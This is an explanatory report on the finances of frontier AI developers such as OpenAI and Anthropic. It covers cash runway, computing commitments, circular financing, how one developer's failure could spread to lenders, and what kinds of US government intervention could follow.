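# Would financial trouble at frontier AI developers bring government intervention? Mechanisms and precedents

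## What financial instability and government intervention mean here

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading Western ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. They commit very large sums to computing, often years before they expect to earn the income to pay for it. If one of them ran out of money, the US government could rescue it, buy part of it, regulate it along with its rivals, or do nothing.

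"Instability" has two meanings that discussions of this topic often mix up. A firm is financially unstable when it may soon be unable to pay its bills. A financial system is unstable when one failure can spread and damage the wider economy, a danger that economists call systemic risk. Firms often fail without disturbing the system. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assesses systemic weakness under four headings in the May edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026): asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing by financial firms, and funding that could dry up. A technology company that is short of cash has no separate heading, but it would show up through its share price, its debts and the institutions that lent to it.

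### What a developer sells and who funds it

Developers sell access to their models. Consumers subscribe to chatbots, while businesses pay by volume to run models in their own software, or buy coding tools for their staff. OpenAI has also sold advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026. In August it said they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its president said in November that most of its revenue now comes from business customers.

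A frontier AI developer's main expense is computing. It needs data centres full of specialised chips to train each new model, before that model has earned anything, and again whenever a customer uses it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on data-centre capacity. Two quarters earlier, it had taken in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on capacity.

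Much of the money comes from equity investors, who buy shares and are last in line for repayment if the company fails. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* lists Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and SoftBank among OpenAI's investors. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent capacity to developers under long contracts and have also bought shares in them. Chipmakers also invest in their own customers, and some promise lenders that chips used as collateral will keep a certain value. Circular financing occurs when a supplier funds a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products. The Federal Reserve drew attention to it in its November 2026 stability report, summarised for Chinese readers in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

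Banks, bond investors and private credit funds (funds that lend to companies directly) also finance the firms that build data centres. These lenders depend on the AI developer even if it owes them nothing, because its rent repays the builder's loan. By October 2026, debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

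An off-balance-sheet commitment is an obligation that binds a company but does not appear in its accounts as borrowing. Leases, guarantees and promises to buy can all take this form. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Federal Reserve found $3 trillion of these commitments at seven large companies.

Google DeepMind, unlike the other two, gets its money from a parent company, Alphabet, which had operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If money grew tight, Alphabet's managers would decide how much to cut, and outsiders might notice only a smaller budget. But Alphabet's funds are limited too. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Alphabet put $51.4 billion into capital spending that quarter and that its free cash flow (what remains after operating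 costs and investment) was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June to help pay for the build-out.

OpenAI has no such parent, and its third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue, which *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported as $10 billion. It therefore has to keep persuading outsiders to put money in.

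Anthropic is harder to classify. It too grew on outside money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $141 billion raised before its stock-market listing, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 19 November 2026) reports a record $81.3 billion raised in the listing itself. But its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably operate for some time without raising more. Its longer-term dependence on outside money comes from its computing contracts. Tully counts $630 billion of them, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure equals more than nine years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $16.8 billion, so the company needs either much more growth or more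 outside money.

### Illiquidity and insolvency

A company is illiquid when it has too little cash to pay what is due now, whatever its long-run value. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets and future earnings are worth.

An imaginary developer has $2 billion in the bank and a $3 billion computing bill due on Friday. Its debts, including that bill, total $10 billion. Its assets, which are the cash plus the present value of its expected future earnings, total $15 billion. The company is solvent by $5 billion, but it will default on Friday unless it can find another $1 billion in cash. A $1 billion loan would let it pay the bill. The loan would raise its debts to $11 billion and its assets to $16 billion, so it would still be solvent by $5 billion.

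Suppose a rival brings out a better and cheaper model, and the developer's assets fall to $6 billion against the original $10 billion of debts. It is now insolvent by $4 billion. The same loan would get it past Friday but leave the shortfall unchanged. To cover the shortfall, someone has to give the company money or overpay for its shares, or its creditors have to accept less than they are owed. An insolvent company can still pay its bills for months if it has enough cash.

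Everything in the example depends on the $15 billion, which nobody can look up. For a real developer, that number is mostly a forecast of sales, including sales of models that do not exist yet. Accounting losses are a poor guide. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 because its rising value had forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. Cash was coming in during the same months.

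Banks face a milder version of the difficulty, and unlike developers, they can borrow from a central bank as lender of last resort when they are illiquid. The ECB's *What is a lender of last resort?* (2019) defines the term as whoever you turn to for urgent funds when every other option has gone. Euromoney's *Lender of Last Resort* sets out the usual rule that the central bank lends against collateral to solvent banks but not to insolvent ones. It lends because a lack of cash can make a sound bank insolvent, for instance by forcing it to sell assets at low prices.

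The rule is hard to apply in practice because a bank that cannot borrow from other banks is usually one whose solvency those banks doubt. The central bank then has to decide quickly whether the bank is solvent, which the market could not do. VoxEU's *The lender of last resort of the 21st century* argues that the panic of 2008 discredited the narrow version of the rule, in which central banks lend to illiquid banks and the Treasury handles any injection of capital. In that crisis, support also went to money market funds and the insurer AIG. A frontier developer has no standing right to borrow from a central bank, and its solvency would be harder to judge than a bank's.

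### What a government can do

The table runs from the weakest form of intervention to the strongest.

| Intervention | What the government does | Public money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials say in public that firms or investors are taking too much risk | None |
| Disclosure demand | Regulators make firms reveal debts, contracts or exposures | None |
| Limits on lenders | Supervisors restrict bank lending to developers or data-centre builders, or make it dearer | None |
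| Government contract | Agencies buy AI services or computing | The price, in return for a service |
| Loan or guarantee | The government lends, or promises to repay lenders if the firm cannot | The sum it lends or guarantees |
| Equity stake | The government becomes a part-owner | Whatever it pays for the shares |
| Nationalisation | The government takes over the whole company | The purchase price and all later losses |

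The order is approximate, because a strict limit on bank lending could hurt a developer more than a small government shareholding would help it. Warnings are already routine. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, spoke about AI and financial stability on 16 November 2026 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). It was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year.

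Oversight means disclosure duties, supervision or limits on firms, with no public money. Rescue means public money, guarantees or emergency contracts that keep a failing firm or its operations going. Some rows of the table can count as either, or as neither. For example, an army that buys chatbot subscriptions is normally just a customer, but it is rescuing the developer if it prepays ten years of subscriptions the week before the developer's loan falls due. A government may also take shares in a healthy company, which is not a rescue.

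Supervisors require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a bad spell, and the central bank lends to them if those run out. In *Why do we need both liquidity regulations and a lender of last resort?*, Carlson, Duygan-Bump and Nelson examine the case for relying on only one of these protections, then explain why both are needed. No US supervisor tells frontier AI developers how much cash to keep, and they have no lender of last resort.

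A backstop is a promise made in advance that the government will cover losses or debts if the borrower cannot. The word entered the AI debate in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief used it and then backed away from it. Unlike a rescue, a backstop may never cost taxpayers anything, and it changes behaviour once lenders believe in it. A fund that expects the US government to repay a data-centre loan will charge less interest and check less carefully whether anyone will rent the building. This incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses is called moral hazard. It can arise even without a formal guarantee, if lenders expect the government to help.

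A government can rescue a company's shareholders, or it can rescue only the company's operations and let the shareholders lose everything. In the second case, the government might lend the company enough to keep its models running through bankruptcy while a court sells the business to a competitor, and customers would notice little. But an AI developer's operations depend on its staff as well as its servers and trained models. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, describes technology companies as groups of talented people, and recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, almost all of the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft. If the engineers left after a rescue, the product would still work but would soon fall behind its rivals.

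### From cash shortage to intervention

For money trouble at one developer to end in a government rescue, five things would have to happen:

1. The developer runs short of cash and cannot raise more.
2. Its losses spread to suppliers, lenders and shareholders.
3. Investors lose confidence in other companies as well, including sound ones.
4. Political leaders decide that acting is better than letting the failure run its course.
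5. Officials have the legal power to act, and money that they may lawfully spend.

The chain can stop at any step, and the steps don't have to happen in the order listed. For example, investors who lose confidence first can cause the cash shortage by refusing to fund the next round. Oversight requires less than a rescue does, because a regulator that already has the power to demand information can use it before anyone has missed a payment.

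People who call a developer "too big to fail" are usually asserting most of this chain. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who now heads global macroeconomic research at the asset manager PGIM, accepts only part of it. He told Axios that a failure of OpenAI would cascade through the companies around it, but he denied that OpenAI is too big to fail, because he does not expect the government to step in. Someone could equally take the opposite view, that the damage would be modest but politicians would pay for a rescue anyway. Anthropic's listing gives that view some support, because the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and politicians may want those investors' votes.

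Governments also have reasons to intervene in AI that are unrelated to a developer's finances. They may fear that a model will be misused, or want their own industry to stay ahead of a rival country's. Albergotti thinks a failing OpenAI should be allowed to fail like other start-ups, but quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that if winning the AI race against China is existential, public money seems "the natural endpoint". By that reasoning, a developer could receive support while it was still solvent, or even if its failure threatened no bank.

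In practice, the motives for intervention occur together. When the Federal Reserve asked for views on the main risks to the financial system for its November 2026 report, respondents mentioned AI more often than anything else. According to 樊, they cited high share prices and complicated AI financing as well as cyberattacks that use AI. If Washington imposed new rules a month after a developer missed a payment, any of these concerns could be the reason.

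Timing alone therefore does not show that financial trouble caused an intervention. The terms of the measure are better evidence. A requirement to hold more cash suggests financial concerns, while a requirement to test models or keep them from foreign buyers suggests safety or security concerns. A measure that also applies to Google DeepMind, whose parent company can pay its bills, is less likely to be a response to financial trouble. The legal grounds that officials cite are weaker evidence, because a government that needs to act quickly will use whatever law is available.

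## How a frontier developer could run out of money

A frontier developer runs out of money when it spends more than it takes in for long enough to use up its cash, and nobody will provide more. Its income can fall faster than its bills because customers pay month by month and can leave quickly, while the developer commits to buying computing power years ahead.

### Following the cash

Most customer revenue depends on how much customers use the models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses paying by use provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These businesses can halve their bills by running fewer tasks, without cancelling anything.

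Some of that revenue pays for the computing that answers users' requests. This computing cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in those six months, or about 15 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue. OpenAI probably spends a larger share of its revenue this way, because more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and answering their questions still takes computing.

Research and training cost far more than running models for customers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the same half-year, four times what it spent on answering customers' queries. If it stopped this spending, it would be very profitable for a while. But its customers could switch to a rival's newer model within weeks, so no developer can go without this spending for long.

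OpenAI also spent far more than it earned in 2025. It took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion went to research and development and close to $6 billion to sales and marketing, which leaves about $9 billion for running the models and everything else. OpenAI intended to run a large deficit, and disappointing sales did not cause the gap, since revenue beat the company's target of $10 billion.

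Staff are another large expense, but developers pay them partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Paying in shares saves cash only while employees expect the shares to be worth something. If they stop expecting that, they will ask for cash instead, probably when the company has the least to spare.

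New funding has to cover any remaining gap. Stan reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion.

### Why a loss is not the same as cash spent

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $39 billion, but its spending exceeded its revenue by only $21 billion. Most of the other $18 billion appears to be a change in valuation, which uses no cash. Like most of Anthropic's $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026, it would reflect the rising value of rights that convert into shares, which the accounts treat as a liability.

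An operating loss excludes most such revaluations, so it is a better guide to cash outflow, but the two still differ. Share-based pay is an operating cost that uses no cash. When a customer pays for a year in advance, the company receives the cash immediately but counts it as revenue month by month. Buying equipment such as chips has the opposite effect, because the company pays at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

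Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, as Tully reports them, show how much the measures can differ. Excluding the revaluation, share-based pay and some other charges turns the $80 billion loss into an operating profit of $1.62 billion. The business also generated about $3.45 billion in cash after spending $482 million on equipment and other capital items, before any new funding.

Anthropic's equipment spending may not stay this small, because the company has started to buy some of its own chips and place them in data centres that other companies operate. Its cash outflow, so far smaller than its reported losses, could then exceed them.

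OpenAI told its investors that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss was about $13.5 billion including share-based pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out.

### The developers compared

The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic. Adjusted operating margin is operating profit or loss per dollar of revenue, excluding share-based pay and some other charges.

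| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss, including share-based pay | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Latest known cash | Not public | $122 billion (June) |
| Purchase commitments, mostly computing | $665 billion (March) | $630 billion |

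The two companies grew at almost the same pace, so the difference in their losses comes from spending. Their revenue figures are not fully comparable, however. Dina notes that Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales. If both counted sales the same way, Anthropic's lead in revenue would be smaller.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and its runway depends on what SpaceX will spend on it. SpaceX can afford a good deal. It raised $85.7 billion from its stock-market listing in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It also earns money from computing that its own models do not use. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity, a contract that came to light in SpaceX's own filing, as Augment's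 *Anthropic's S-1* recounts. The investment firm InterCapital puts the contract at up to $45 billion through May 2029, for the use of SpaceX's two Colossus data centres.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, would receive this $3.75 billion a quarter from Anthropic even if nobody used Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity, so they have much less to rent out if their own sales fall. The arrangement also makes SpaceX partly dependent on Anthropic's ability to pay.

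### The runway calculation

Runway is how long a company can keep paying its bills from the cash and funding it already has:

**Runway in quarters = (cash + committed funding) ÷ net cash outflow per quarter**

Committed funding is money that investors have bound themselves to pay, not money they have only discussed. Net cash outflow is everything the company pays out, including for equipment, minus what customers pay it. If customers pay the company more than it pays out, as they did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it has no net outflow and the formula sets no limit.

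The formula assumes a constant outflow, which a fast-growing company never has. A hypothetical developer has $45 billion in cash. This quarter it takes in $10 billion and pays out $18 billion, so the outflow is $8 billion and the formula gives a runway of 5.6 quarters. But its costs grow by 10% a quarter, and its managers expect revenue to grow by 20%. The table compares their plan with a slightly worse outcome, in which revenue grows by 18%. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

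| Quarter | Costs | Revenue at 20% growth | Cash left | Revenue at 18% growth | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 11.8 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 21.8 | 13.9 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 3.4 | 27.0 | −4.4 |
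| 8 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 4.1 | 31.9 | −7.6 |

If the plan works, the developer's cash falls to $3.4 billion and then starts to rise. If growth is only two percentage points lower, the developer runs out of cash in the seventh quarter, and if growth is 15%, it runs out in the sixth. Investors would have little warning, because for the first year the developer's cash looks almost the same under the plan as it does with growth two points lower.

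The developer whose revenue grows at 18% is illiquid, but it may well be solvent. At the same growth rates, its revenue overtakes its costs in the tenth quarter, and it needs less than $9 billion of new money to get there. Whether anyone provides the money depends on whether they believe revenue will overtake costs as projected.

Nobody can forecast a developer's growth to within two percentage points. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and by almost 50% in the third. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% over the same period.

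OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, so outsiders can only estimate how long its money will last. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year, an average of $11.25 billion a quarter, according to a report by The Information relayed by Paktechstan, the news site that published *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The company has raised the $122 billion described above and at least $11 billion more this autumn. If all of this reaches its account during 2026, it will end the year with about $88 billion, plus whatever it held at the start. At this year's pace, $88 billion would last almost eight quarters, until late 2028.

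This estimate could easily be wrong. Investors in very large rounds often pay in instalments and may attach conditions to the later ones. OpenAI's outflow will also change as new data centres open and it starts paying for them. If the outflow doubled, the $88 billion would last just under a year.

### A stalled funding round

OpenAI's autumn fundraising has fallen short of its own targets. Around September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it now seeks $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that it had raised $11 billion by 6 November. In early December Faisal, drawing on the Financial Times, still put the total at about $11 billion and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.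 One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a higher figure from CNBC, $15 billion, which is still a quarter below the $20 billion target.

The $11 billion would cover about one quarter of OpenAI's cash outflow. If the estimate of its reserves is roughly right, the company does not need the rest to pay its bills this winter. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that people close to the round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing. That description suits OpenAI's interests, but it is consistent with these figures.

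The delay to the listing matters more, because a listing can raise several times as much as this round. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially to go public, a week after Anthropic announced its own filing (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). OpenAI first expected to list in 2026 but has moved the date to the first half of 2027. Until then it must rely on private funding. Two investors told the Financial Times that it may have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves.

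### How a company without debt can still fail

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI had no debt. Its lease liabilities were under $750 million, and its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, less than that of the software company Salesforce. But it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly computing, and this did not appear as debt on its balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) names Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon among the companies OpenAI relies on for capacity.

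These promises act like debt because the developer must pay even if it has fewer customers than it expected. Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion to build a data centre. It must pay the lender a fixed amount each year, and its accounts show a $50 billion liability. Now suppose a cloud company borrows the money and builds the data centre, and the developer signs a ten-year contract to rent it. The developer again owes a fixed amount each year, and would have just as much trouble paying it if its revenue halved, but the later years of rent may never appear among its liabilities.

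The rental contract is safer for the developer because the developer usually pays nothing until the supplier delivers working capacity, even if the building is late. But it is also more dangerous, because a cloud company that isn't paid can switch off the servers, while an unpaid bank usually has to go to court. Without the servers, the developer couldn't run its models and would lose the revenue from them.

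Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of agreed cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business, so Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $44 of computing for each dollar that customers are bound to pay. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

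How much financial strain these commitments cause depends on when the payments fall due. InterCapital lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, which averages about $10 billion a year. The SpaceX contract is less than half that size but runs for only about three years, so it costs up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's total of $630 billion, as Tully counts it, would come to $63 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, slightly less than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Over five years it would be $126 billion a year, nearly twice that revenue.

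If the bill did reach $126 billion a year and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, the company would be short $58 billion a year before paying any staff. Its cash in June and the $81.3 billion from its listing add up to about $200 billion, which would cover that shortfall for a little over three years. Williams (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company can pay easily if growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to its ceiling.

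### What a developer can cut, delay or renegotiate

A developer can most easily drop spending that it has planned but not yet signed for. Futurism has reported that OpenAI already made massive cuts to its spending plan. A spending plan includes purchases that the company only intended to make, so the cuts may not have released OpenAI from much of the $665 billion.

About 30% of Anthropic's $630 billion in signed contracts is cancellable, so it could probably get out of about $189 billion at some cost. It must pay the other $441 billion or so even if the chips sit idle, unless its suppliers agree to change the terms.

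A supplier may agree to renegotiate if it can rent the capacity to someone else. When computing is scarce, a cloud company loses little by letting a struggling customer go, and may even get a better price from the next one. But if demand for AI has fallen everywhere, the supplier has no one else to rent to and still has its own loans to repay. A developer will therefore find it easiest to renegotiate when it is the only one in trouble. A supplier that owns shares in its customer has a further reason to be patient, since a default would reduce both its revenue and the value of its shares.

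Anthropic has also been trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel. These contracts fix some of its income in advance, as its bills are fixed. They also bring in less revenue per task, and the $10.8 billion total shows that a large mismatch remains.

Spending on staff and marketing is easier to cut than spending on computing contracts, but it is smaller. If OpenAI had spent nothing on sales and marketing in 2025, it would still have paid out $15 billion more than it took in.

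### The optimistic case

OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its sales. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue, before share-based pay, and in the third it lost $1.09. Its revenue had almost tripled in a year. If revenue keeps growing much faster than costs, the quarterly loss will soon start to shrink, as it does in the left half of the runway example.

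A developer can move from heavy losses to a positive cash flow within about six months, as Anthropic did. In late 2025 it was still spending more on computing than it earned. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose by only 135%. Williams reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, and that at the end of June Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash.

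Falling unit costs may not become profit, because competition can force developers to pass the savings on to customers. OpenAI's strong third quarter was partly due to what Bloomberg, according to Dina, called aggressive price cuts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to lower its prices. If the two companies keep matching each other's cuts, customers will get most of the savings and the computing contracts will be no easier to pay.

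OpenAI's forecasts also leave little room for error. Faisal reports that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. It needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the 2026 figure, which is plausible because its annualised revenue at the end of September was roughly $50 billion, even after a downward revision in October. Revenue would then have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027 to reach that year's figure. At 25% a quarter, it would reach about $91 billion, leaving a shortfall of $14 billion, which is more than the $11 billion OpenAI has found so far in its current funding round.

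Investors are still willing to invest in AI in general. The SpaceX and Anthropic listings together raised $167 billion within six months. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its proposed range, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, according to CBS News. But the sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had earlier talked of, which has made OpenAI's valuation harder to defend.

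OpenAI can still lower that price. Selling $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion means giving up about 1.6% of the company. At half the valuation it would give up 3.2%, which existing shareholders would dislike but could easily bear. A company that investors still think valuable can nearly always raise cash this way. But employees' shares would lose half their value on paper, and the next round would be harder because new investors would ask why the price had dropped.

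## How one developer's failure could spread

If investors will not buy a developer's shares at any price, the developer stops paying its suppliers, and the cloud companies that rent servers to it lose money first. They lose a month or two of unpaid bills, then the years of rent they were expecting. SpaceX would stop receiving $1.25 billion a month if Anthropic failed. OpenAI has promised its suppliers about $665 billion in future payments, but it does not owe them that money yet.

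Microsoft and Amazon sell many other things and could probably absorb the loss. The firms that build data centres have less to fall back on. In its annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, considered what would happen if the largest technology companies cut their investment. Contractors, chipmakers, AI developers and private lenders would all lose revenue at once, and engineering and construction firms have "comparatively weak" balance sheets (Fortune, 2026). One developer's failure would have this effect only if it convinced the technology companies that they had built too much.

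Chipmakers would mostly lose future orders. Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) said in her speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans and carried out only a small part of them. Dropping a plan that nobody has lent against causes no default, but it takes work away from builders and slows the economy. AI-related investment added roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025, by some estimates cited in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

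### Defaults on data-centre loans

Technology companies often pay for data centres through a separate company that owns the building. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which several sponsors put in some equity and the new company borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. A large technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt. Its rent repays the loan, but most of the debt stays out of its accounts, which the BIS calls "shadow borrowing".

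Whether an AI developer's failure leads to a default depends on who signed the lease. If Microsoft leases the building and OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, Microsoft still owes the rent if OpenAI fails, so the lenders receive their money and Microsoft's shareholders bear the loss. But if the developer signed the lease itself, the lenders have to rely on a guarantor or on whatever they can get for the building and the chips.

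Lenders may also have less protection than they think. Some leases contain exit clauses, and Fortune quotes a BIS warning about "the same asset being pledged multiple times". If two lenders each count on selling the same $1 billion of chips, at least one will get less from the sale than it expected.

Chips are poor collateral even when only one lender has a claim on them. They have a useful life of four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), so chips seized at three years old will soon be obsolete. The lender would also be selling at a bad time, because the failed developer's other lenders would be selling similar chips.

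Chipmakers' promises to lenders about the future value of chips are called residual value guarantees. They are risky because chipmakers would have to pay out when chips are cheap, which is also when their own sales are likely to be weak. Meta has also given a residual value guarantee, for $28 billion, which it does not record as a liability.

### How a circular deal unwinds

It is hardest to see who would lose when a supplier has funded its own customer. In an invented deal, five things happen:

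1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer.
2. A data-centre company buys $25 billion of chips from the chipmaker. Its owners put in $5 billion, and a private credit fund lends it $20 billion.
3. The fund raises $12 billion of that loan from its investors and borrows $8 billion from a bank.
4. The developer agrees to rent the chips for five years at $6 billion a year.
5. The chipmaker guarantees that the fund will get at least $12 billion for the chips if the loan goes bad.

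In the first year, the developer spends the chipmaker's $10 billion on rent ($6 billion) and staff ($4 billion). The data-centre company uses the rent to pay $1 billion for power and $2 billion in interest, and to repay $3 billion of its loan from the fund, which leaves $17 billion owed. The fund uses that $3 billion to repay the bank, and now owes it $5 billion.

The companies look healthy at this point because the chipmaker has reported $25 billion of sales and the developer has paid on time. Yet the developer may never have had a paying customer. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge in real deals too.

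Then the developer fails, and its shares become worthless. The data-centre company has no tenant and defaults. The fund seizes the chips and sells them for $9 billion, and the chipmaker pays the $3 billion it owes under the guarantee. The last column of the table shows a worse outcome, in which the chips fetch only $4 billion and the chipmaker cannot honour its guarantee. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

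| Party | Money put in | Loss if chips sell for 9 | Loss if chips sell for 4 and the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Owners of the data-centre company | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Investors in the fund | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Bank | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 23 | 28 |

The bank loses money only if the chips sell for less than $5 billion and the chipmaker cannot pay. The table leaves out the $24 billion of rent that the developer will never pay. The other parties were relying on that rent to get their money back, so including it would count the same loss twice.

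The chipmaker may even come out ahead. If the chips cost it $8 billion to make, it earned $17 billion on the sale and lost $13 billion afterwards. Its shareholders could still lose heavily. If they expected a sale like this every year and valued the company at 20 times its annual profit, losing those sales would take $340 billion off its market value, about 15 times all parties' combined direct losses.

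Real circular deals are larger. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that 14 deals made since 2023 and reviewed by the International Monetary Fund involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The average deal exchanged about $68 billion of funding for $100 billion of promised revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue and its investors' stakes would lose value, which would make the debt riskier.

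These totals do not show how much money had changed hands or how likely the promises are to be kept. The $300 billion of equity would also not necessarily absorb losses on the $650 billion of debt. In the invented deal, the chipmaker put its $10 billion into the developer, but the data-centre company owed the debt, so the equity did not protect the fund once the rent stopped.

### What the Federal Reserve's figures cover

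The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report has a section on borrowing for data centres, which none of the previous five editions had, according to Lichtenberg. News reports often quote its figures together, although the figures measure very different things.

| Figure | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| More than $680 billion | New debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Debt from earlier years |
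| About 31% | Advanced computing's share of the investment-grade (low-risk) debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026 | Riskier borrowers, and debt from earlier years |
| More than $3 trillion | Unstarted leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own commitments, and the chance that a guarantor will have to pay |
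| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US bank groups' exposure to big technology firms, data-centre builders, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities | Other banks, and how much of the money the banks would lose |
| 87% | Survey contacts who named AI as a leading risk for the next 12 to 18 months | How likely they thought trouble was |

The borrowing has grown very fast from the $130 billion that companies issued in all of 2023, when it was less than 6% of the investment-grade total. But most of the borrowers in 2026 were highly rated technology companies, as 樊 notes, and they would still owe the money if a developer failed. Most of the large technology companies' bonds also run for more than five years, according to the BIS, so frightened lenders cannot demand early repayment. The separate companies that own data centres may have to refinance sooner.

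Public debt outstanding for advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. Nobody knows the full total, because private loans are hard to count.

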